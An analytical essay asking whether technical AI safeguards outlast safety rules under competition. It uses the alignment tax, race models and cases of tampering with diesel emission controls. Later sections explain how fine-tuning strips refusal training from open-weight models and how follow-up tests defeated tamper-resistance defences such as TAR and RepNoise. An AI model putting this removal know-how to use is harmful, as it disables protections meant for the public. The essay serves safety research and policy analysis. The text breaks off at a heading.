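# Do technical AI safeguards last longer than safety rules under competition?

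## The belief that technical fixes outlast rules

AI developers and the governments that oversee them have two broad ways to limit the harm advanced AI systems do. The first is a *technical safeguard*, a safety measure built into a model or the system around it. For example, a developer can train a chatbot to decline requests for nerve-agent recipes, or run a separate program that scans its answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The second is a *policy constraint*, a rule about what the developer may or must do, whether set by a legislature or by the company itself. Examples are a law that requires tests before release and a company's promise to hold back a model that fails them. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a survey of proposed measures, sorts them in much the same way, putting board oversight under governance, and alignment training and content filters under technical controls.

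Many people expect technical safeguards to last longer than policy constraints when companies compete, an idea that long predates AI. They reason that a rule works only as long as people obey it, and a rival's lead gives them a reason to stop, whereas a device keeps working once built.

### Weinberg's technological fix

The best-known advocate of this belief was Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) dates the term "technological fix" to 1965 and finds an early version of the idea in letters that Weinberg wrote just after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. Riots seemed to come in hot weather, so Weinberg proposed air conditioners for slum dwellings, at about $40 million for 150,000 homes, but no replies to his letters survive.

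Weinberg made a better argument a year later in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He wrote that a social problem exists because many people behave in some unwanted way, so solving it means persuading each of them to change, while solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. His clearest example is birth control. The pill works only if a woman's motivation holds "day in and day out", whereas an intrauterine device requires her to decide only once. Another example, which he took from the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader, is that safer cars reduce deaths faster, and probably more surely, than campaigns for careful driving. In speeches to engineering graduates in the early 1970s, which Johnston quotes, Weinberg extended this argument to duration, saying that American politics runs on a four-year cycle, "far shorter than the time span of technology".

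In the car example, though, somebody still has to get manufacturers to fit the safer parts. Weinberg agreed with his critics that putting a fix into effect takes "a positive social action". He called such fixes "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them, and thought their greatest use might be to give slower social change time to happen. His later proposals relied even more on institutions. After the Nixon administration removed him from Oak Ridge in 1973 for criticising reactor safety in public, he proposed building safer reactors in remote, guarded clusters, with a permanent "nuclear priesthood" of specialists to tend them, as Johnston recounts.

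### Machine guards and instructions

Workplace safety experts have made a similar preference part of their standard guidance. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, ranks five kinds of protection by general effectiveness:

1. elimination, which takes the hazard away altogether;
2. substitution of something less dangerous;
3. engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation;
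4. administrative controls, such as training, job rotation and limits on who may enter an area;
5. personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators.

The top three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts to AI a related ranking from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It orders measures by where they act, starting with the training data, then the model, the surrounding system and the wider ecosystem, and treats that as a guide to their effectiveness.

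According to CDC, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, block the hazard at its source, need little action from the user, stop users from modifying them, and do not make the work harder. Workers are more likely to defeat a guard that fails the last two tests. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, which the German statutory accident insurers ran between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers defeat the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on the other 17.2%. They do it mostly where a guard slows or blocks a job, above all when clearing faults. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 15% for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. More than a fifth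 had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat a guard, and some machines arrived with parts for bypassing the interlock.

These are estimates from people who chose to answer a questionnaire, so the 27.2% is rough. The contrast between obstructive and unobtrusive guards is more reliable because the same people judged both. It is less clear whether tampering has declined. In an earlier study, published in 2006, around 1,000 experts estimated that 37% or more of stationary industrial machines were affected, according to DGUV. Regulators have since required manufacturers and operators to remove the incentives for tampering, and most respondents to the later survey thought the practice had declined, but in wood and metalworking firms they still put the figure at 39.6%.

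Tampering also depended on management. An estimated 33% of machines had been tampered with where managers tolerated it, compared with 22.9% where they did not. So a machine's guard stays in place partly because there is a rule against tampering and someone enforces it.

### The AI versions

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers called *weights* (or parameters), which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns their preferences, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that score highly. *Refusal training* uses such methods to teach a model to decline certain requests. The same weights store this tendency to refuse and everything else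 the model has learned.

*Filters* are separate programs that inspect a user's request or the model's answer and block what they classify as dangerous. *Monitoring*, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term, is the continuous automated observation of a system in use, so that the provider can limit what the system does. These layers help, but none is fully reliable. Sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Developers therefore combine several layers.

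Which layers of safeguards survive depends on who holds the model's weights. With a *closed-weight* model, customers send requests to the developer's computers. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) notes that this lets the developer restrict uses, watch for misuse, cap volumes and cut off abusers. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The developer's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers, so the downloaded copy keeps only the safeguards trained into the weights. The new owner can remove even those by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Once released, such models "cannot be contained", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than a year.

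A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, which developers use to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests or avoids some other fault. Many company rules depend on the results of such tests. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all contain if-then commitments, under which the company will put certain protections in place if tests show that a model has reached a given level of capability. Twelve companies published frameworks in 2025, but implementation is mixed and outsiders find the commitments hard to verify, according to the *Second key update* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

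Governments can go beyond voluntary promises. A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature, and undoing it normally takes another vote. An *executive order* is a US president's instruction to federal agencies, which the next president can revoke with a signature. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* noted in February 2026 that only a few regulatory regimes had begun to make AI risk management practices legal requirements.

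### The alignment tax

AI researchers have added an economic argument to Weinberg's. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the *alignment tax* is what a developer gives up to achieve it. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. The broader term *safety tax* covers what a developer gives up for any safeguard, whether compute, speed, capability, time or customers.

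If the alignment tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version of a system. If it is total, the aligned version is useless, and developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, places the real tax somewhere between these extremes and gives Christiano's two responses: find companies and governments willing to accept the tax, or do research that reduces it. Methods that reduce the tax appeal to people who doubt that rules will hold, because they don't require anyone to sacrifice anything.

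Early measurements were encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested models with and without a prompt that cast them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Among models further trained on computer code, small ones did clearly worse with the prompt, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. A few months later, OpenAI's team found that RLHF lowered some test scores, and that mixing ordinary training text back in recovered most of the loss. The team called this good news because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

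But those OpenAI models, known as InstructGPT, mostly did what users told them, even when the request was harmful, which was perhaps their greatest limitation, according to the paper. The low tax applied to making a model more obliging, which customers wanted anyway, not to making it refuse requests. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, made a similar caveat in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, where he noted that customers' preference for the aligned model did not account for the tax from content restrictions.

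Leike separates lost performance from development expense and release delays, and proposes measuring it in extra compute. If the safer model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match the original model, it uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. Producing four answers on a tenth of tasks adds 30%, though Leike writes 40% because he counts the answer the model would have given anyway. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive because customers can switch providers so easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he grants that the products differed in other ways.

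His argument also has a condition. Companies in a fierce market cannot afford a significant tax if nobody enforces common standards, but with enforcement, their rivals would all pay it too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that the tax could even become an "alignment subsidy" if law-abiding systems reduced a company's liability. In both accounts, what a safeguard costs depends partly on the rules around it.

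*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeats the claim that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to add and do little damage to capability. However, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compared how alignment techniques could fail and found that the ones that are easy to adopt, including RLHF, share many weaknesses, while some harder ones do not. If competition favors the easy techniques, developers may end up with several safeguards that all fail together.

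Developers may also adopt a safeguard that doesn't last. A low tax explains why a developer would install a safeguard and leave it there, but it doesn't deter a user who has downloaded the weights and wants the refusals gone, because the refusals block what that user is trying to do.

### What counts as wearing down

*Erosion* is the loss of a measure's protective effect, and it takes three forms, each with a counterpart on the other side.

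| What has happened | Technical safeguard | Policy constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is gone | *Removal*: someone strips it out, for instance by fine-tuning | *Repeal*: a legislature, president or company withdraws the rule |
| It exists, but nobody applies it | *Abandonment*: the developer switches it off or leaves it out of the next model | *Non-enforcement*: the rule stands, but nobody checks or penalises breaches |
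| It is in use, but protects less | *Loss of function*: attackers find a way round it, or developers train to the test | *Redefinition*: its authors change the terms so that it demands less |

Real cases can fit more than one row. A company that revises its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, may drop one commitment and reword another in the same document.

Safeguards and rules can be compared on four measures. The first is how long the measure worked after its release or entry into force. The second is what it takes to weaken the measure: computing bills and expertise for a safeguard, and votes, lobbying or reputation for a rule. The third is who can weaken it, since one anonymous person with a downloaded file is a very different threat from a parliamentary majority. The fourth is whether the protection came back. German workers restore the guard after the job on most of the machines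 where they bypass it, and a legislature can pass a repealed law again, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

Even with those measurements, a fair comparison is difficult. The first company frameworks date from 2023, so the record is about three years long, and nobody can yet say whether an AI rule or safeguard will last a decade. Failures are also far more visible than successes. Researchers publish their results when they break a safeguard, and news outlets report when a company drops a promise, but there is no public trace when a filter blocks a dangerous request or a company keeps its word. Counting known failures would make both rules and safeguards look weaker than they are, probably by different amounts.

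Technical safeguards and rules also affect each other. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies use safety evaluations and frameworks to steer regulators towards voluntary standards. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who responded to a proposed California law in 2024 by calling the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail. A safeguard can work well and still help to delay a law, in which case it partly causes the law's weakness.

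Rules can also stay on paper long after they have stopped binding anyone. Half of the respondents to the German survey knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated guard. Testing a model will usually reveal a broken safeguard, but reading a rule doesn't reveal whether anyone still follows it. The repeal date is therefore only the latest date on which a rule could have stopped working. To find the actual date, an outsider would need to know when the rule last made a company do something it would rather not have done, and companies seldom publish that.

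## Why competition wears down any costly safety measure

Companies rarely publish their reasons for keeping a safety measure, but the choice depends on a few quantities, and they are the same for a technical safeguard and a rule. Let *c* be what the measure costs the developer in compute, delay or lost customers. Let *b* be the benefit the developer itself gets from it, such as fewer lawsuits or more trust from buyers. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches the developer without the measure, and *F* the penalty that follows. A developer that looks only to its own interest keeps the measure if

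*c* ≤ *b* + *pF*

Harm to others counts only to the extent that it affects the developer through *b* or *F*. *F* is a fine or a ban if the developer breaks a law, and mostly reputational damage if it breaks its own promise. If no rule requires a safeguard, *pF* is zero, so *b* alone has to cover the safeguard's cost.

Competition mainly affects *c*. When a rival drops a safeguard, its product gets cheaper or faster, so a company that keeps the safeguard loses customers as well as compute.

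### A $10 billion example

Suppose a developer has a compute budget of $10 billion. One safeguard uses 20% of it, close to the share researchers have measured for one kind of monitoring, and another uses 1%. The maximum fine is $1 million, as in California's law on frontier AI.

| | 20% safeguard | 1% safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (*c*) | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Benefit needed if the $1 million fine is certain | $1.999 billion | $99 million |
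| Fine needed if *b* is zero and the chance of being caught is 50% | $4 billion | $200 million |

The fine makes almost no difference to either decision. Even if the regulator caught every breach, a $1 million fine would only outweigh the savings from dropping a safeguard that used less than 0.01% of the budget. A fine of $1 million for every day of breach would total $365 million over a year, enough to outweigh the savings from dropping the 1% safeguard but not the 20% one. A regulator that could keep the product off the market would threaten a far larger loss than either fine.

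The $2 billion is also a low estimate of *c*, because it is only what the developer paid for the compute. *c* is higher if that compute would have put the company ahead of its rivals.

### When the user holds the weights

For someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, *c* is the nuisance of the safeguard. Most people never ask for anything the model would refuse, so their *c* is about zero and they have no reason to remove the safeguard. A person who wants the refused answers gets no benefit from the refusals, and nobody is likely to catch them changing a file on their own computer. Their *b* and *pF* are both near zero, so even a small nuisance is a reason to remove the safeguard.

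Removing the safeguard also takes work, *r*, so this user keeps it if *c* ≤ *b* + *pF* + *r*. A developer can ignore *r*, since switching off a monitor saves money, but for the user *r* may be the only large term on the right. Researchers who work on *tamper resistance*, meaning how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, are trying to raise *r*.

### The race model

How much a safety measure sets one developer back in a race depends on what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far safety falls when each team responds to the others.

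In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is enmity. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

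Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than watching a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

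*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

with *s* capped at 1. Extra rivals lower safety through the 1/*n* term. A team that will probably lose gets little from its own precautions, because they only matter if it wins. In the terms of the keep-or-drop condition, more rivals mean a smaller *b*.

The authors also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

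| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) reports the surprising result that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. This is a problem for transparency rules, because published test results show each company how near its rivals are. The paper judged that real teams had almost no such information, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is harder to believe now that companies publish benchmark scores with each release.

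However, adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. Enmity (*e*) affects the risk in every case. In the example with five uninformed teams, halving *e* cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are only useful for comparing cases. The model also has a single finish line, while AI companies release product after product and can add safeguards between releases. In the model, an unsafe product never loses customers. In *AI arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. The same discussion includes a suggestion to add a government regulator.

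That is easy to do in the case with no information, by charging every team a penalty in proportion to the safety it leaves out. With five teams and the numbers above, the teams choose full safety once the penalty for having none reaches 30% of the value of winning. A $1 million fine for having no safety would therefore be large enough for a prize of up to about $3.3 million.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

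A badly placed safety rule can do harm even without competitors. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a supply chain in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a firm that serves hospitals, adapts and sells it. Both can spend money on performance and safety, but the specialist can only add to the levels the developer has reached. Buyers pay for both performance and safety, and the two companies share the revenue. Before either company spends anything, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both.

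In the authors' basic example, buyers pay 1 for each unit of safety, the companies split the money evenly, and adding an amount *z* of safety costs *z*². Each company therefore adds 0.25, the point at which another unit would cost it more than its half of the revenue. Their solutions give these results under different rules:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
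| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the developer only | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second row shows how a minimum can lower safety. Without one, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. With a minimum of 0.4, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer adds nothing. Adding nothing saves the developer 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.05 in revenue, so it stops contributing, and safety falls to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below that range, the developer is better off contributing as before, and above it, the minimum is higher than the level the market already provided.

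With rules on both companies, each makes more money than it would without regulation (0.4375 instead of 0.375, counting performance). They could not reach this result by agreement, because once the developer had spent its share, the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised. Laufer and his colleagues call the law a commitment device for this reason.

They prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule. They also found cases of backfiring among 49,686 simulated games in which the companies could bargain over how to split the revenue.

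The result depends on buyers paying for safety voluntarily. If they paid nothing, unregulated safety would be zero and no minimum could reduce it. It also depends on the specialist being able to make up for what the developer leaves out, which is doubtful for some AI risks. For example, a hospital supplier can add a filter but may not be able to repair a fault that came from the original training. The model also assumes strict penalties for breaking the rule and only one developer, with competition left to later work. It is therefore a good argument for putting rules on the general developer, but weaker evidence about what rules do when developers compete.

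Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, suggests that weak rules could also do harm by using up political support for stronger ones, and that a duty to publish and follow a safety framework might lead companies to write frameworks that require little of them. He found inconclusive evidence on whether small laws lead to bigger ones. He still supports weak rules, partly because they can reveal dangerous behavior, but thinks strong ones are much better.

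### Does safety research help the reckless?

Some advocates of regulation argue that safety research could make matters worse without regulation. Suppose researchers show that advanced models need an extra safeguard, and no law requires one. Cautious developers adopt it and slow down, so reckless developers who skip it pull ahead. Their stronger models attract more investment and help build the next generation, which widens the gap, and eventually the leading developer is one that skipped the safeguard.

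How fast this happens depends on *c*. Suppose a full compute budget doubles a company's capability every year, and a safeguard reduces the yearly gain by the share of compute it uses. After five years, a company that gave up 20% of its compute for safeguards would have 59% of the capability of a rival that gave up none. A company that gave up 1% would have 98%, and a single good idea could make up the difference. The argument is therefore strong only for safeguards that use a large share of compute.

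The argument also depends on caution always slowing a company down, which isn't true of every safety technique. Customers preferred OpenAI's models after RLHF, for example, and even a reckless company would adopt a technique like that just to increase sales. So far the leading companies' models have stayed close in capability, although their safety practices differ. Still, there is some evidence that caution can lose a company customers, even if it has not yet made one fall out of the leading group. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, the US government designated the company a supply chain risk, a step meant to keep federal contractors from using its products.

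A cautious company can also keep up with its rivals by dropping the safeguard. The survival of companies with a cautious reputation is therefore poor evidence that their safety measures have survived.

The usual reply is that research makes safeguards less burdensome for everyone, including the reckless. The race model supports this. If research halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, the risk with five uninformed teams falls from 60% to 20%, the same improvement as from halving enmity. Armstrong and his colleagues also recommend steering research towards technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Dickens thinks a public standards body could make good practices easier for companies to adopt by setting out the state of the art in safety.

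In the $10 billion example, research that cut a safeguard's cost from 20% of compute to 1% would save $1.9 billion, but a company that got no benefit from the safeguard would still be $99 million better off without it, even after paying the fine. The research would also reduce the penalty needed to keep the safeguard in place from $4 billion to $200 million, assuming a 50% chance of being caught. A legislature is much more likely to pass the smaller penalty, so cheaper safeguards make effective rules easier to enact.

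Research also can't remove every disadvantage of a safety measure. If a company turns down a profitable contract on safety grounds, it loses the profit, and better engineering won't bring it back. Similarly, a user who wants an answer that an AI system refuses to give will find a more reliable refusal more frustrating.

### Diesel trucks

Diesel emission controls are a good test of the condition, because they are technical safeguards that the law requires but many owners would rather not have. A modern diesel truck has a filter that traps soot and a catalyst that uses a fluid to break down nitrogen oxides. Software runs both and warns the driver when something fails. The US Clean Air Act prohibits disabling these controls or selling parts that do so.

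Manufacturers fit the controls because they must certify their vehicles with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them in the United States. For them, *F* is the loss of the American market. With these controls, a modern diesel pickup emits 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s, according to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020).

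Owners, by contrast, have reasons to remove the controls. The controls take time and money to maintain, removing them can improve power or fuel economy, and nearly all the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to other people. EPA investigators collected sales records from 26 companies that dealt in "defeat devices", the software and parts that disable the controls, and counted each piece of removal software as one truck. They estimated that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 pickups in about a decade, or 15% of the trucks that originally had them. Over their lifetimes, those trucks will emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, as much as 9 million additional trucks with working controls would emit.

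This figure covers only sellers the agency had investigated, two weight classes of pickup, and trucks whose owners had removed the controls completely, so EPA warns that it is not a national estimate of tampering. The true share was probably higher.

In 2020, an individual owner risked a civil penalty of up to $4,819, but federal officials mostly pursued manufacturers and sellers and left owners to the states, so *p* was small. One business charged up to $4,500 per truck to disable the pollution software remotely (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern*). A customer who paid $4,500 must have valued removing the controls at least that much. If the chance of the maximum fine was 1%, the expected fine was about $48.

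Sellers were more likely to get caught, but the financial penalties were small compared with their business. Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, lists several cases. One man helped sell or install more than 250,000 devices, and he and his company faced $10 million in fines and penalties, or about $40 a device, when the law allowed up to $4,819. Another paid a $25,000 fine after his company made $5 million in gross profits, according to prosecutors. He also got four months in prison, which may well have deterred people more than the fine did.

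Volkswagen kept its access to the market in a different way. In 2015 investigators found that the company had installed devices to trick emissions monitoring in millions of diesel cars worldwide, including about half a million in the United States, according to *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The penalty for failing certification was enormous, so Volkswagen manipulated *p*. Its cars passed the test, but their emissions controls protected much less on the road.

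The government has since reduced both *p* and *F* without changing the law. EPA had begun a national drive against defeat devices during Donald Trump's first term and made it an enforcement priority for 2020 to 2023. But in January 2026, during his second term, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop criminal tampering charges, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Presidential Memorandum and EPA Guidance on Vehicle Tampering* (2026). In July Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such crimes. By November the administration had gutted the department's environmental division, which had started dropping cases, according to SEJ's *DOJ Environmental Unit Meant to Protect People Has Started Dropping Cases* (2026).

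Removing the controls is still illegal, as it was in 2020, and still carries civil penalties. In a June 29 memorandum, the president told EPA to consider giving those penalties low priority, but only for people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles "to their original configuration", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Lowers the Cost of Living* (2026). Will Humble, a former head of Arizona's health department, told Reichley that the softer enforcement was discretionary, so he did not expect lasting harm unless the next president had a similar agenda.

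EPA has also proposed to weaken a safeguard that protects the other safeguards. If a truck runs out of the fluid that its catalyst needs, the engine automatically loses power, so the driver has a strong reason to refill it. In July 2026 the agency proposed to end these power cuts (Wolfe, 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*) but keep the numerical emission limits (Guillén and Anchondo, 2026, *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*). In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight environmental groups objected that ending the power cuts would encourage tampering. They estimated that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles through 2055 could rise by as much as 38%. This estimate comes from opponents of the change, who said the agency had published none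 of its own. The proposal was still not final in mid-November (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*).

The condition fits the manufacturers, the sellers and Volkswagen well. It fits the owners less well, because it predicts more tampering than EPA found. The expected fine was tiny and the savings were real, yet most owners left the controls alone, unless the true number of tampered pickups was more than three times EPA's count. Some would not have wanted to break the law even with little chance of getting caught, which fits the condition only if *b* includes the value of a clear conscience. Others may have decided that tampering wasn't worth a bill of up to $4,500.

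## Removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Removing the safeguards from a downloaded AI model costs far less than disabling a truck's emission controls. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the built-in safeguard that has best resisted removal in open-weight language models would take less than $100 of computing to undo. This assumes the attacker already has suitable training material. This cost is *r*, the work of removal, in the keep-or-drop condition, and it is even lower for ordinary refusals.

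### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The model usually goes on to refuse if it opens with an apology and to help if it opens by agreeing. Refusal training mostly changes which opening is likely. The title of a 2024 paper cited in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) is a call for safety training that goes more than "just a few tokens deep".

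The model learned the facts behind a harmful answer before refusal training, from a vastly larger body of text, and refusal training leaves them in the weights. In 2023 Jain and co-authors wrote that fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" over what a model can already do, a passage that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes as its epigraph. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to change how the model starts its answers, without teaching it anything dangerous.

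Researchers found this out soon after companies began releasing chat models that others could fine-tune. In 2023 Lermen and co-authors reported undoing the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, and Zhan and co-authors did the same to GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released, through fine-tuning. A few steps of further training were enough to remove refusals, according to the review of this early work by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. (A *step* is one small adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples.)

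Some of the same researchers had also shown in 2023 that users could remove refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on harmless customer questions may end up with one that answers harmful questions too, probably because every fine-tuning example shows the model answering. Later tests have confirmed the effect in many models.

By 2024 researchers were trying *unlearning*, further training meant to delete a particular kind of knowledge from a finished model. Most of these methods hid the knowledge instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Ten examples on another subject can't teach a model virology, for instance, so that knowledge must still have been in the model.

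### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known attempt to make safeguards stick is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The developer then repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how much of the safeguard survives, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do worse. Written as a formula, the training looks for weights *θ* that minimise

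*A* × (safeguard lost after an attack on *θ*) + *B* × (ordinary ability lost in *θ*)

where *A* and *B* set how much each loss matters. The second term is necessary because filling the weights with random numbers would also defeat every attacker, at the price of a useless model.

The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps. Tamirisa and his co-authors then tested the finished model against 28 longer ones, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. The results for the biology questions, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, were much better than for earlier methods:

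| Percentage of answers correct | General knowledge, before attack | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 65.8 | 31.2 | 57.7 |
| TAR | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that tamper resistance was a tractable problem, although two of the 28 attacks still succeeded. Both were of a common type that needs little compute, and they expected future work to fix this easily. A version of TAR for refusals did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

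The 12-point drop in general knowledge under TAR is a heavy safety tax, and it matters as much as the two failures. A developer whose rivals release models of similar quality every few months would have trouble selling a model that had lost that much, however well it resisted tampering.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues reran the original attacks, with small changes, on the published TAR model and a similar defence called RepNoise. The first change was to repeat each attack five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The original tests had used a fixed order, so every repeat gave the same result. With the order varied, the best of the five runs raised the TAR model's biosecurity score above 60% for each of the three attacks tested, close to the undefended model's score. RepNoise failed in the same way under some of the original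 attack settings.

Other small changes had similar effects. The attacks worked more reliably with a standard piece of training software than with the defenders' own code. An early version of the TAR model gave up answers without any attack. When the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format, its score rose from about 25%, the level expected from guessing, to more than 45%. A second version fixed this fault but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

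Fine-tuning on unrelated material also undid much of both defences. A hundred harmless examples were enough to restore much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biology score largely recovered after training on text that TAR's developers had chosen because it did not contain the forbidden knowledge. Neither method had removed what it was supposed to remove. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few steps of an attacker's training unstable, which hinders the attacker but protects much less than removing the knowledge would.

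Another criticism in the study is that an average across attacks can look good even if some of them succeed completely. Of TAR's 28 attacks in the biology tests, 20 were variations on one approach with the same training data. If, for example, 26 attacks left the model with a score of 28.7% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be 31.3%, the figure in the table, even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

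Qi and colleagues allow that such defences may still make attacks harder, and compare them to safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Claims about defences for open-weight models need to be equally specific about the attacker's tools and time.

For now, safeguards resist fine-tuning only briefly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers introducing a defence often say it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that the best of these defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. This gap is a reason to discount any new defence until other researchers have attacked it.

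### TamperBench

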